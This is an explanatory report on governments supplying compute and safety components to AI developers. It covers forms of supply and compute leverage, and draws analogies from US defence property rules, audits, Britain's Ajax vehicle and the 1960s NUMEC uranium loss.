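# Government supply of compute and safety components to AI developers

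## What governments supply and the three problems it raises

Governments have long funded research into new technologies, bought the results and regulated the firms that sell them. In the 2020s, several governments have also started to give private AI developers things they need for their products. Governments usually provide compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, but in a few cases they provide a safety filter, a test or information about threats.

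A supplied input is anything a public body gives, lends or subsidises for a developer to use in its own product. The developer still makes and owns the product. A government that buys chatbot licences for its civil servants is a customer rather than a supplier, because it contributes nothing to the product. Supply agreements bind only the firms that sign them, unlike a regulator's rules, which bind every firm in its jurisdiction. A government that owns a developer, or builds a model itself, makes the decisions that a supplier leaves to the recipient.

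Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, proposed that governments go as far as building "public AI", meaning models open to everyone that public bodies fund, provide and govern, perhaps through a national agency or something like a library. Their main argument was that an agency that has built and operated a model regulates better, because it gains practical experience that writing rules cannot give it. They also expected citizens to have more influence over a public service than over the drafting of industry rules, and researchers to get access to the inner workings of large models that companies keep closed. A dependable public service would also protect industries that rely on one or two private models from sudden policy changes by the models' owners.

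The same paper is a proposal and does not test any of the benefits. It acknowledges that people will ignore a public model unless it is roughly as good as the private ones, and that a state offering such a service may become liable for harm. Supplying inputs avoids much of this risk, because the private developer has to make the competitive product. But it also gives up part of the benefit, because officials who administer computing vouchers learn a lot about procurement but little about training a model.

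### Compute and how to count it

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip originally designed to draw images for video games. It performs many calculations at once, so it also suits AI, and developers now train and run most AI models on GPUs or similar chips.

To train a model, a computer works through a very large body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means giving the finished model an input and calculating its output. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that one training run takes far more compute than one answer, but that most AI compute goes to running models because so many people use them. A developer therefore needs a large block of connected GPUs for a limited period,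 then steady capacity for as long as the product has users, and it must pay for that steady capacity itself if public support covers only training.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, often bill by the chip-hour, and governments grant machine time in the same way. One GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour. Since a year has 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours, a grant of one million GPU-hours works out as follows:

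1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114 GPUs running for a year

The same grant would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for just under six weeks. It would be worth $5.6 million at the estimated 2023 price that Sastry and colleagues used for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, of about $5.60 an hour. They assumed that an H100 in a training run achieves 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a million hours yields about 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 they cited for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

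New chips do more work per hour than old ones, so analysts often convert computing capacity into "H100 equivalents". The research group Epoch AI counted more than 15 million of these worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That much hardware could deliver a million H100-hours in four minutes.

### The forms of supply

In the most literal form of supply, the state lends hardware to a firm for use on the firm's own premises and keeps title to it. US defence contractors have worked this way for decades, using government-furnished property to perform their contracts.

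Under a grant of machine time, a public body runs a computer, or pays an institution to run it, and the recipient logs in remotely to use an allocated number of hours. The open language model BLOOM came about this way. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) traces the project to an administrator of Jean Zay, a French public computing cluster, who invited the company Hugging Face to stress-test the machine. The arrangement also gave the public side a demanding user who would show whether the cluster worked.

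A government can also pay part of a developer's bill for renting compute from a commercial cloud, through a voucher, credit or rebate. The Chinese city of Shenzhen covers up to half of compute costs from an annual budget of 500 million RMB, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026).

A government can also share a purchase with a cloud company, an arrangement somewhere between public machines and vouchers. Both contribute money or equipment, and the company typically also provides the operating expertise. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute, combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions (Davies and Vipra, *Computing Commons*, 2025).

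In the remaining form, a public body may supply a safety component or restricted information, without any computing capacity. A safety component is a part of an AI system, or a test applied to it, meant to prevent or detect harm. One example is a classifier, which sorts content into classes such as dangerous and harmless. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that government cybersecurity agencies test AI companies' defences against sophisticated attacks and continuously share intelligence with them. These are illustrative project concepts, so they are evidence of what people in the field want, not of what governments have done.

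The choice between these forms may affect what recipients do with the help. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI in scientific papers, found that public allocations of computing infrastructure were associated with more engagement with AI and more use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Credits were associated with less use of open-weight models and no detectable difference in whether papers engaged with AI. These are correlations among academics, and scientists who already prefer commercial models may be more likely to apply for credits. Still, the pattern fits Sastry and colleagues' worry that credits, which are quick to set up because they need no new institution, can strengthen the largest cloud providers.

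### Why chips give a supplier leverage

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest account of why a government might influence AI through compute rather than data, algorithms or skilled people, pointing to four properties of compute.

- **Detectability.** Large AI installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, in the crudest case by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same moment.
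- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and compare their speed and memory.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few firms make the most advanced chips. Most come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only one company, ASML, produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

Epoch AI estimates a smaller share for Nvidia, a little over 60%, when the count includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves (*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, 2026). Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Five large technology companies controlled 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This concentration has both benefits and drawbacks for a government that wants to supply compute, since it usually has to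 buy from the same few firms. Some of the officials and experts whom Davies and Vipra interviewed said that governments weaken their bargaining position when they set out to buy hardware specifically for AI.

The argument from these properties applies only partly to government supply. A government can withhold only the chips it controls, and a developer with enough money can rent others. The leverage also shrinks once training ends, because the recipient then holds a model, a file it can copy and run elsewhere. Very little of the argument applies to a classifier or a threat report. Sastry and colleagues themselves contrasted chips with information, which is hard to control once it is out, and cited the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

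Their paper offers a framework but no results from supply programmes. It describes its policy ideas as "brief and exploratory", and its authors disagree about which would be desirable. They also expected compute to become a less effective policy tool over time, as better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that some kinds of training improve a model far more per unit of compute than others. The number of GPU-hours in a grant is therefore a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be.

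### Motives and doubts

The easiest motive for governments to cite is cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* described capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and few universities or young companies can compete for chips in that market. Many economists would say the state should simply give these developers money, a view Sastry and colleagues acknowledged. Supply in kind makes more sense when chips are scarce, or when the state wants a say in how recipients use them. Chips were scarce in 2024, when even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. The scarcity may be returning, since a May 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page has demand for model output growing much faster than supply.

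National independence is another common motive. India's AI programme aims to "ensure tech sovereignty" (quoted in *Sovereign AI*, 2025), and other governments worry that foreign cloud companies could raise prices or come under political pressure. Another motive is public benefit. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends shared public compute for projects the market neglects, with transparent eligibility rules, independent review and workloads that users can move between providers. Safety is a less common motive, though Sastry and colleagues suggested steering compute towards protective technologies, such as cyberdefence, so that they arrive before the dangers they address. These aims can conflict, because a programme meant to produce a national champion will choose different recipients from one meant to spread access widely.

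The first doubt is about demand. Davies and Vipra found that governments decide how much to spend on AI computing largely by judgement, because reliable forecasts do not exist. They also found that most researchers and start-ups need a small group of GPUs rather than the giant installations that attract press coverage. *Sovereign AI* warns that India could end up with stranded resources if it does not match its GPUs with suitable datasets.

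Public investment may mainly enrich private firms, a problem Davies and Vipra call "value capture". They recommend published criteria and independent advisory bodies to resist lobbying. Even without favouritism, help may go to a few organisations that already know how to apply. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a compute subsidy to a developer always leaves consumers better off, but it is worth the public money only if a weighted sum of compute and data-preparation costs stays below a threshold. Governments usually offer the subsidy because costs are high, which is when this condition is less likely to hold. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that if a subsidy goes to firms that use a model, the model's developer can respond by changing its fees, which may cancel part of the benefit.

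Government supply also risks concentrating power. A state that decides who gets a scarce and important resource can favour its allies, and powerful companies have a reason to try to capture the office that allocates it. Sastry and colleagues listed both centralised control and regulatory capture among the risks of their own proposals.

### Control, accountability and integration

**Control** concerns what the supplier can require in return, whether it can check that the recipient complies, and what it can do if the recipient does not. Suppose a ministry lends a start-up 500 GPUs on condition that it publishes its model. After training ends, an investor offers the start-up a large sum to keep the model private. The ministry can take back its GPUs, but the start-up already has the model, so the ministry can force publication only by enforcing the contract.

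Governments also have difficulty checking how developers use the compute they are given. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a data centre operator can tell from billing and basic technical data how much compute a customer has used and probably whether the job was training. The operator would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Under a voucher scheme, the cloud company holds even the basic records, and the ministry sees them only if its contract provides for it.

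**Accountability** concerns who is responsible if the input fails, if someone misuses the product built with it, or if the public money achieves nothing. Suppose a government laboratory gives a developer a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents. The developer makes it less sensitive because it was rejecting ordinary chemistry homework, and a dangerous answer gets through. The laboratory blames the new setting. The developer replies that the original was unusable, and no outsider can tell who is right because the laboratory's test data are secret. Stricter control can make such disputes worse. If the laboratory had forbidden any change to the setting, it would have been harder to hold the developer responsible for the homework the classifier blocked.

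**Integration** concerns whether the input works inside the recipient's system, at the time and on the scale the recipient needs. Davies and Vipra reported that teams struggle to connect different types of chips, or even large numbers of the same chip, and that both governments and recipients often lack people with the right software skills. Nvidia's GPUs require Nvidia's own software, CUDA. A company might win 200,000 GPU-hours on a public machine, to be used within six months, and then discover that the machine's chips cannot run its code. If its engineers need seven months to rewrite the code, the hours will expire before training can start.

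## Government property in defence contractors' hands

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has long given its contractors machines, test instruments, vehicles and parts to use in their work for the military. Detailed rules govern this property, and auditors have checked for decades how well officials and contractors follow them.

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers purchasing by US federal agencies. Part 45 sets out when and how officials should furnish property. Officials then bind the contractor by putting a standard clause, 52.245-1, in the contract.

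The government is rewriting the whole FAR under an executive order of April 2025 but has hardly changed the rules on property. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 45*, told procurement staff at the General Services Administration that the new Part 45 contained minimal deletions and minor plain-language edits, with no changes to clauses. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 45* (2026) has required defence contracting officers to use the new text since 16 March 2026. Agencies apply the new text as an approved deviation from the old one while the FAR Council takes the new rules through public comment. By September 2026 the council had proposed formal rules in two rounds (FedScoop, *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process*; Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*), but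 neither included Part 45.

### When officials may furnish property

Contractors normally have to bring everything they need. Under the FAR Council's *Part 45* (2025), an official may furnish property only after clearly demonstrating four things:

- furnishing it is in the government's best interest;
- the benefit significantly outweighs the extra cost of administration, including eventual disposal;
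- the government does not take on substantially more risk;
- the government cannot meet its requirements in any other way.

A contractor's inability or unwillingness to supply its own equipment is not a sufficient reason for the government to provide it. Many AI compute programmes would have difficulty meeting that rule, because they exist to help developers who cannot afford or obtain enough chips.

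Officials also have to offset the advantage a bidder gains from government equipment it already holds. When they compare bids, they adjust the offers by the rent the bidder would otherwise have paid. The adjustment affects only the comparison, and the winner still uses the equipment free for the government's work.

The rules in Part 45 cover tangible property and expressly exclude software and intellectual property. A GPU lent to a contractor is therefore government-furnished property, but a classifier is not, so the parties would have to write their own terms for it. Machine time also fits the definition poorly, because the contractor logs in to a computer without taking possession of it. The rules also apply only to property that a contractor needs for a government contract. A start-up that borrows public chips to build its own chatbot has no such contract. Part 45 therefore does not apply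 to most AI programmes, though they could copy its terms.

### Ownership, permitted use and rent

Under the FAR's *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021), the government keeps title to everything it furnishes, even when a contractor attaches the item to something the government does not own. A government GPU installed in a company's server would still belong to the government. In South Korea, private cloud companies similarly host publicly owned GPUs in buildings the government does not own.

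The government can also acquire title to equipment that a contractor buys for a contract and charges to that contract, which the FAR calls contractor-acquired property. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this property in a separate 2025 report. The audits described below concern furnished property.

A contractor may use the property only for the contract in question, unless the contract provides otherwise or the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) agrees. It needs similar permission to take parts from one item for use in another. The contracting officer can at any time, by written notice, reduce the amount of property, substitute other items or withdraw permission to use it. The contractor can then ask for a change to the contract to compensate.

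These powers over equipment are strong, but they do not extend to a model trained on it. An agency that wanted the model, or safety tests on it, would have to provide for that elsewhere in the contract.

A contractor needs written permission, and usually has to pay rent, to use government property for commercial work or its own research and development. If the contractor expects commercial work to exceed 25% of total use, a more senior official has to approve it first. The government can revoke its permission during the rental period and require the contractor to return the property at its own expense.

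For equipment, the contractor can base the rent on an independent appraisal of comparable commercial property or use a formula:

hourly rent = 2% of the purchase cost ÷ 720

If the government paid $36,000 for a GPU, the rent would be $36,000 × 0.02 ÷ 720 = $1.00 an hour. A contractor that used the chip continuously for a 30-day month (720 hours) would pay 2% of its price, so the government would need 50 months of such use to recover what it paid. The contractor pays only for hours of commercial use, including set-up and maintenance time.

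Sastry and colleagues' 2023 cloud price of $5.60 an hour for an H100 is not directly comparable, because it also covers electricity, cooling and the building. But a formula based on purchase cost does not account for scarcity, so a contractor with permission to train its own products on government chips could use them for well below the market price during a shortage.

Part 45 also lets nonprofit organisations use government property rent-free for research, development or education if the use is in the national interest, does not directly benefit a profit-making organisation, and gives the government a direct benefit, such as free rights to use the results. A public compute programme could adopt the last condition with little change.

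### Records, losses and return

For each item, the contractor records a description, the quantity, the cost, the location and what eventually happened to it, plus a unique identifier where one is available and necessary. The contractor must also count the property periodically, and government officials may inspect both the property and the records at reasonable times. Defence contractors must report receipts, transfers and shipments in a government online system within seven business days.

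If DoD finds serious weaknesses in a contractor's property system, the contractor has 30 days to respond. After a final finding, the contractor has another 45 days to fix the problems or submit an acceptable plan. DoD also disapproves the system and withholds payments if the contract includes a withholding clause.

Many people would expect a borrower to pay for anything it loses. Under the standard clause, the government usually bears the loss. Suppose a cooling failure destroys 50 borrowed GPUs. The contractor pays only if one of these applies:

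- insurance or another source covers the loss, in which case it pays up to that amount;
- the loss resulted from wilful misconduct or lack of good faith by its managers;
- the government had already found its property management inadequate, and had withdrawn its acceptance of the risk in writing after the contractor failed to correct the problem in time.

In the last case, the contractor can still avoid liability by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that its practices were adequate when the loss occurred or that poor practices did not cause the loss.

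A stricter version of the clause makes the contractor responsible for any loss of government property after it is delivered to the contractor, except for reasonable wear and property properly used up in the work. The more lenient version applies to cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, and to fixed-price contracts for which the contractor certified its cost data. DoD extends that version to other negotiated fixed-price contracts.

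"Loss" in these provisions excludes normal wear, manufacturing defects and obsolescence, so a contractor owes nothing if borrowed chips become outdated. The provisions also do not settle who is liable if the contractor's product injures someone, so a company excused for losing a GPU could still be responsible for injuries its model causes.

When the contractor no longer needs an item, it has 30 days to report the item for disposal. For property left at the end of the contract, the limit is normally 60 days. The government then looks for another use, first within the owning agency. It should give instructions within 120 days of accepting the contractor's list. If it does not, the contractor may be able to claim storage costs from day 121. This delay could be expensive for AI chips, because a GPU loses much of its value during four months in a warehouse.

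### Late, unfit and "as is" property

A contract's delivery dates are based on the expectation that government property will arrive on time and in suitable condition. If it arrives late, the contractor can make a timely written request for an equitable adjustment, a change to the price, the schedule or both that reflects the effect of the delay. The contracting officer has to consider the request but does not have to grant it in full. A contractor that disagrees with the decision can pursue a formal claim.

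If the property is unfit, the contracting officer first responds to a written request by telling the contractor how to fix the problem, which may mean repairing, replacing, modifying or returning the item at the government's expense. The officer then considers an equitable adjustment. This process applies even if the defect appears only after installation, which matters for computing equipment because incompatibilities often show up only when engineers connect everything.

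Under the FAR clause, the government is not liable for breach of contract when its property is late or unfit. The contractor can seek an adjustment to the contract but cannot recover, for example, profits it lost on other work because its engineers were busy.

The government can also furnish property "as is". The contractor can inspect it first, but the government makes no promise that it works or suits the job, and the contractor pays for any repairs or replacements. The disclaimer covers the property's condition and does not mention delivery dates, so a contractor could still seek an adjustment if the property came late.

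A contractor may learn little from a brief inspection about whether 1,000 used GPUs will run reliably together for weeks. A careful bidder would ask to run its own software on a sample, or raise its price to cover the risk.

A related rule protects contractors from defective government instructions. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), George Spearin had contracted to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The government's plans required him to move a section of sewer, and he rebuilt it as specified. After heavy rain and a high tide, the new section burst and flooded the site. A dam that the plans did not show, inside a connecting sewer, had added to the pressure. Spearin refused to continue unless the government accepted responsibility, and the government cancelled his contract.

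The Supreme Court ruled for Spearin because the government, by specifying how to build the sewer, had implicitly promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. General clauses requiring the contractor to inspect the site and check the plans did not cancel that promise.

Later courts have distinguished between specifications that prescribe how to do the work and those that only state the required result. If an agency tells a contractor to connect its GPUs with a particular network design and the design cannot carry the traffic, the contractor has a *Spearin* argument. If the agency asks only for a model that reaches a certain accuracy, the contractor bears the risk of its choice of network.

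### An example: 1,000 GPUs arrive 90 days late

Suppose DoD hires a company, at a fixed price, to train a model that analyses aircraft maintenance records. The contract promises 1,000 government GPUs on 1 March, and they arrive on 30 May. The lost capacity is:

1,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 2,160,000 GPU-hours

At $5.60 an hour, that much cloud time would cost about $12.1 million. The company is not automatically entitled to this sum, because an equitable adjustment compensates it for the delay's effect on its work, not for the rental value of the missing chips.

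Imagine that 20 engineers had nothing else to do for 60 working days, at $1,000 each per day, and that the company paid $200,000 a month for an empty data hall. Its extra costs were $1.2 million for the engineers and $600,000 for the hall, or $1.8 million in total. It could ask DoD to pay that amount and move the deadline back by 90 days. To succeed, it would need to show that:

- the contract listed the GPUs and their delivery date;
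- they arrived late, and the company made a timely written request;
- the late delivery caused the idle time;
- it really incurred the costs, and they were reasonable.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of the claim. If DoD discovers that the data hall had no electricity until day 60, the company could not have used the GPUs before then, so only the last 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, would count. That period has 20 working days, so the claim would fall to $400,000 for engineers and $200,000 for the hall.

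If the company rented replacement GPUs, it could try to claim the rental cost. It would have to justify renting instead of waiting, and it would be wise to get the contracting officer's agreement first. DoD might also object that the company needed only a few hundred GPUs in the early months, when engineers typically test code and prepare data.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, DoD would normally pay the idle engineers' allowable costs as they arose, and the parties would mainly need to agree on a new schedule and cost estimate. In both cases the public pays for the government's delay. The company bears any costs it cannot prove, as well as commercial losses such as losing a customer to a competitor.

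A company that gets a 90-day extension to its schedule should also ask to keep the GPUs longer, because the extension is of little use if the government takes them back on the original date. A start-up with a compute grant would have none of these rights unless its grant agreement provided for them.

### What auditors found

The rules are thorough, but DoD has often failed to follow them. Frank Conahan, a senior GAO official, told a Senate committee that contractors held about $26 billion of government equipment and material in September 1986 (Conahan 1988, *DOD's Management of Government Property Furnished to Defense Contractors*). That total excluded another $19 billion of property, such as real estate and special tooling. Conahan thought even the $26 billion was probably too low, because some contractors had not reported, many had incomplete records, and DoD had no independent system for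 checking them.

Conahan's testimony drew on two decades of audits and on new work at selected military sites and contractors. Because auditors chose those sites, its examples show what kinds of failure occurred but not how common each was. Officials often ignored the rule that contractors should normally supply their own property. Only one of the 20 Air Force maintenance contracts that auditors reviewed, and none of the eight Navy contracts, included a written justification for supplying the contractor with material.

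The government was also sometimes the more expensive source. One Air Force contractor bought air compressor doors for $21 each on the open market, while DoD's catalogue price was $253.

Controls on individual orders were easy to get around. One contractor, limited to 90 units of an electrical part, ordered 855 in one day through 45 requests for 19 each, just under the 20-item limit. These orders used up DoD's entire stock.

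Another contractor held $526 million of material and passed its annual property reviews, yet Navy auditors estimated that $146 million of it might be surplus. The reviewer had checked only whether the government had authorised each issue of material, not whether the contractor still needed it. An agency that lends GPUs could make the same mistake if it verified that each one went to an approved project but did not measure how much it was used.

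GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) provides better evidence about current record-keeping. Auditors visited five contractor locations to test three Air Force record systems. They selected items from the records and looked for them on site, then selected items on site and looked for them in the records.

| Record system and location | Errors among items selected from the records | Errors among items selected on site |
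|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pods, Raytheon, Arizona | 0 of 53 | 0 of 56 |
| Vehicles and other equipment, Sheppard Air Force Base, Texas | None | 2 of 17 |
| Vehicles and other equipment, Eglin Air Force Base, Florida | None | None |
| Stock Control System, Reliance Test & Technology, Florida | 14 of 58 | 4 of 38 |
| Stock Control System, Standard Aero, Texas | 31 of 68 | 27 of 36 |

The report's summary is more alarming than its details justify. According to the summary, auditors could not locate 18 of 96 items at Reliance and 58 of 104 at Standard Aero, but those figures combine the two kinds of test. All 14 errors in the Reliance records concerned equipment that had already gone back to the Air Force. Of the 31 errors at Standard Aero, 17 were wrong quantities, three were misclassified items and only 11 were missing items. The auditors also chose the five locations partly for practical reasons,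 so the error rates there do not represent the Air Force as a whole.

Even so, the Stock Control System contained no serial numbers, so if a contractor held several identical instruments and returned one, the Air Force could not tell which one had come back. It therefore risked buying equipment it already had. The Air Force told GAO that it was working to add serial numbers, but GAO's page about the audit still listed both recommendations as open.

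Contractors on the F-35 fighter programme had reported losing more than a million spare parts, worth over $85 million, since 2018, according to a 2023 GAO report. The programme office had reviewed fewer than 2% of those losses. DoD did not keep its own property records for the pool of parts, partly because officials had not agreed whether the parts counted as government-furnished property.

AI chips should be easier to track than oscilloscopes and spare parts, because they have serial numbers and their owner can often identify them remotely. But an accurate inventory would show only where the chips are.

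### Britain's Ajax vehicle

Government-supplied equipment can cause problems in the finished product even when it arrives on time and is recorded correctly. Britain's Ministry of Defence had this problem with Ajax, a family of armoured vehicles. The ministry had a £5.5 billion contract with General Dynamics Land Systems UK for 589 vehicles, but it supplied some of the equipment itself, including the crews' headsets and the 40mm cannon, which it bought under a separate contract.

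During trials, soldiers reported hearing problems and other symptoms linked to noise and vibration. The ministry paused the trials in November 2020 and again in June 2021.

A soldier's headset blocks some of the vehicle's noise, but the intercom can add more. A vehicle could therefore meet a noise limit inside the cabin and still harm soldiers' hearing if the customer's headset blocked less sound than the manufacturer had assumed. The manufacturer could blame the headset, and the customer could reply that a quieter vehicle would have been safe with the same headset. A contract can prevent much of this argument by setting the limit at the soldier's ear, with the actual headset in use, and by stating who must test the vehicle and headset together.

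The ministry published an internal review of the noise and vibration problems in December 2021. David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, recorded its position that General Dynamics had built a vehicle that was unfit for purpose and did not meet the contract. King also criticised the ministry and the Army for failing to act on earlier warnings.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in March 2022 that the ministry had paid about £3.2 billion and received 26 vehicles by December 2021. The ministry and General Dynamics still disagreed about whether the vehicle was safe. The headsets could explain only part of the dispute, because they did not affect the vibration.

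## Government uranium for private reactors

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the law did not let them own the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, therefore lent it to them. Defence contractors normally hold government property only to do the government's work, but many of the AEC's borrowers used its uranium in their own businesses.

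Most reactors need enriched uranium. In natural uranium, only about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to 2% to 4% for an ordinary power reactor and to around 90% or more for weapons. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986) traces the government's monopoly on reactor fuel to the enrichment plant it built during the Second World War to make bombs.

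The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private ownership of enriched uranium. The 1954 act kept the ban but let licensed companies hold the material while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) retained title to it. Congress declared in the 1954 act that its paramount aim was to contribute as much as possible to national defence, and that it also aimed to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise". In February 1956 the president approved the release of 40,000 kg of nuclear material for reactors at home and abroad, the AEC reported that year.

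Officials expected the arrangement to be temporary. Commissioner Murray hoped that commercial suppliers could meet most of private industry's demand in about five years, according to Atomic Energy Commission minutes on the 1955 uranium price schedule. Three decades later, Montange found that the government was still the only enricher in the country.

### The lease and its price

The AEC at first wrote a separate lease for each company, then introduced a standard one in May 1960. The General Accounting Office (1967), as GAO was then called, described its main terms. The company had to:

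- pay for any uranium it consumed or lost, as well as a charge for using the rest;
- report its receipts, shipments, losses and stock;
- keep adequate records and show them to AEC inspectors;
- from July 1963, count its stock at least once a year and try to keep leased uranium apart from other nuclear material.

These terms were stricter than the standard defence clause, under which the government usually bears the loss of its property.

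The use charge worked like interest on a loan. A company did not have to buy its uranium, but each year it paid the AEC a percentage of the uranium's value. The rate was 4.75% in a 1962 contract between a Westinghouse laboratory and the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which processed uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. At the end of 1966, NUMEC held about 1,625 kg of U-235 worth about $19.5 million. A year's charge on all of it would have been:

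$19,500,000 × 0.0475 = $926,250

The use charge came to $570 per kilogram of U-235, which had an average value of $12,000 per kilogram. If NUMEC had lost 10 kg, it would have owed another $120,000. Its actual bill for use charges was much lower, because it held most of its uranium under fixed-price government contracts, which generally did not include the charge.

As a subsidy, the AEC also offered to waive the charge for up to seven years for companies that built demonstration reactors under its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which began in 1955. At 4.75% a year, a seven-year waiver was worth about a third of the value of the fuel. The companies still had to pay for the uranium they burned.

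### Relying on prudent businessmen

When the AEC wrote its licensing rules in 1955, it considered making companies meet detailed standards for guarding and accounting for uranium, but decided against it. Officials reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would look after such valuable material because they had to pay for losses. They also expected criminal penalties, which included death for the most serious offences, to deter theft.

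AEC inspectors still visited the plants, but they had few standards to judge them by. In January 1966 guidance to its field offices, the AEC acknowledged that a company financially responsible for its uranium might refuse to improve its controls unless inspectors could show a loss of control or a breach of contract. The AEC also told inspectors that opinions on such a company's inventory management were "not appropriate".

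### The missing uranium at Apollo

NUMEC received its first leased uranium in December 1957. Its plant turned enriched uranium into materials for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap.

In October 1960 inspectors told NUMEC to set up controls that would show where in the plant it was losing uranium. In 1962 they found that the company still could not tell, and that it had not counted its stock between March 1961 and May 1962. After a one-day visit in February 1963, the AEC called the company's performance "very commendable". In April 1964 the AEC told NUMEC that its controls were inadequate and warned that it might cut off the supply, but the company continued to receive uranium.

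The loss emerged when NUMEC had to settle its contract to make fuel material for a nuclear rocket engine for the Westinghouse laboratory. It had received about 1,013 kg of U-235 and delivered 713 kg in acceptable products, so it owed the government the remaining 300 kg. In 1965 NUMEC said it could not settle on time and asked to transfer the balance to another agreement, which would have postponed payment for any losses. The AEC insisted on a physical count first, which showed an apparent loss of 53 kg on 30 April.

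NUMEC rejected that figure, arguing that the AEC had ignored recoverable uranium, including uranium trapped in about 700 air filters. Workers also dug up two pits of buried waste and recovered about 7.4 kg. In November 1965 an AEC team tried to reconstruct all the plant's losses since 1957:

178 kg lost in total − 84.2 kg from known causes = 93.8 kg unaccounted for

The known causes included accidents and discharges into sewers and chimneys. The unexplained remainder could include measurement errors, mistakes in the records and unknown losses. The total was about 1.2% of all the U-235 the plant had received. The AEC team considered this higher than at comparable plants, but not unexpectedly high.

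Neither the AEC nor the GAO could establish when or where the 93.8 kg had disappeared. NUMEC had mixed uranium from different jobs, and its records of movements within the plant were incomplete. Supervisors had also destroyed many production records, apparently by accident, while cleaning up during a strike in early 1964.

In November 1965 NUMEC agreed to pay $1,134,849 for about 94 kg that it still owed under the Westinghouse contract. The 94 kg covers only that contract, while the similar figure of 93.8 kg for the unexplained loss covers the whole plant. NUMEC later returned uranium worth about $301,000 and paid the remaining $834,000 in cash. Use charges and interest brought its cash cost to about $928,700. Its final shortage on the contract was about 67 kg.

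The General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the settlement gave the government reasonable financial protection. But the price of the uranium did not reflect the danger of losing it. A later GAO review estimated that skilled people could make a crude nuclear weapon from about 17 kilograms of uranium. At $12,000 a kilogram, NUMEC would have owed roughly $200,000 for losing that amount. A company that owed only the price of lost uranium had no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent a loss, even if the public would have wanted it to spend far more.

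Some people suspected that the uranium had secretly gone to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. The AEC team found no evidence of this but could not rule it out, and GAO found none in 1967. GAO investigated again in 1978, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) concluded that this review, by then declassified, highlighted the mystery instead of resolving it. *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggested that the only way to find out might be to dig up a nuclear waste dump.

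Ordinary process losses could plausibly explain the missing uranium, because NUMEC did dusty, experimental work and the AEC could trace nearly half the total loss to known causes. But the poor records that make those losses hard to prove would also have made theft easier.

The AEC changed its policy in 1966. In January 1967 it approved rules requiring companies with more than minimum quantities to submit written control procedures to the AEC and count their stock every year. GAO thought the AEC should have gone further at NUMEC, for example by stationing an inspector at the plant.

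### From leases to paid enrichment

The AEC had already asked Congress in March 1963 to end compulsory government ownership. Montange attributed the request partly to cost, because the government would have had to finance a growing stock of fuel for every private reactor. The AEC also thought utilities would feel more secure if they owned their fuel.

The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of August 1964 allowed private ownership of "special nuclear material", the legal term for enriched uranium, plutonium and a few similar materials. The act also allowed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to sell enrichment as a service from 1969. A utility could buy natural uranium, deliver it to a government plant, pay for the processing and own the enriched uranium. After 1970, the AEC could generally supply its own uranium to licensed power reactors only by selling it, not leasing it.

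The AEC kept considerable control even without owning the uranium, because utilities still needed its enrichment plants. It refused at first to enrich foreign uranium for use in US reactors, in order to protect American mines. In 1974 it adopted a plan to phase out the restriction between 1978 and 1983.

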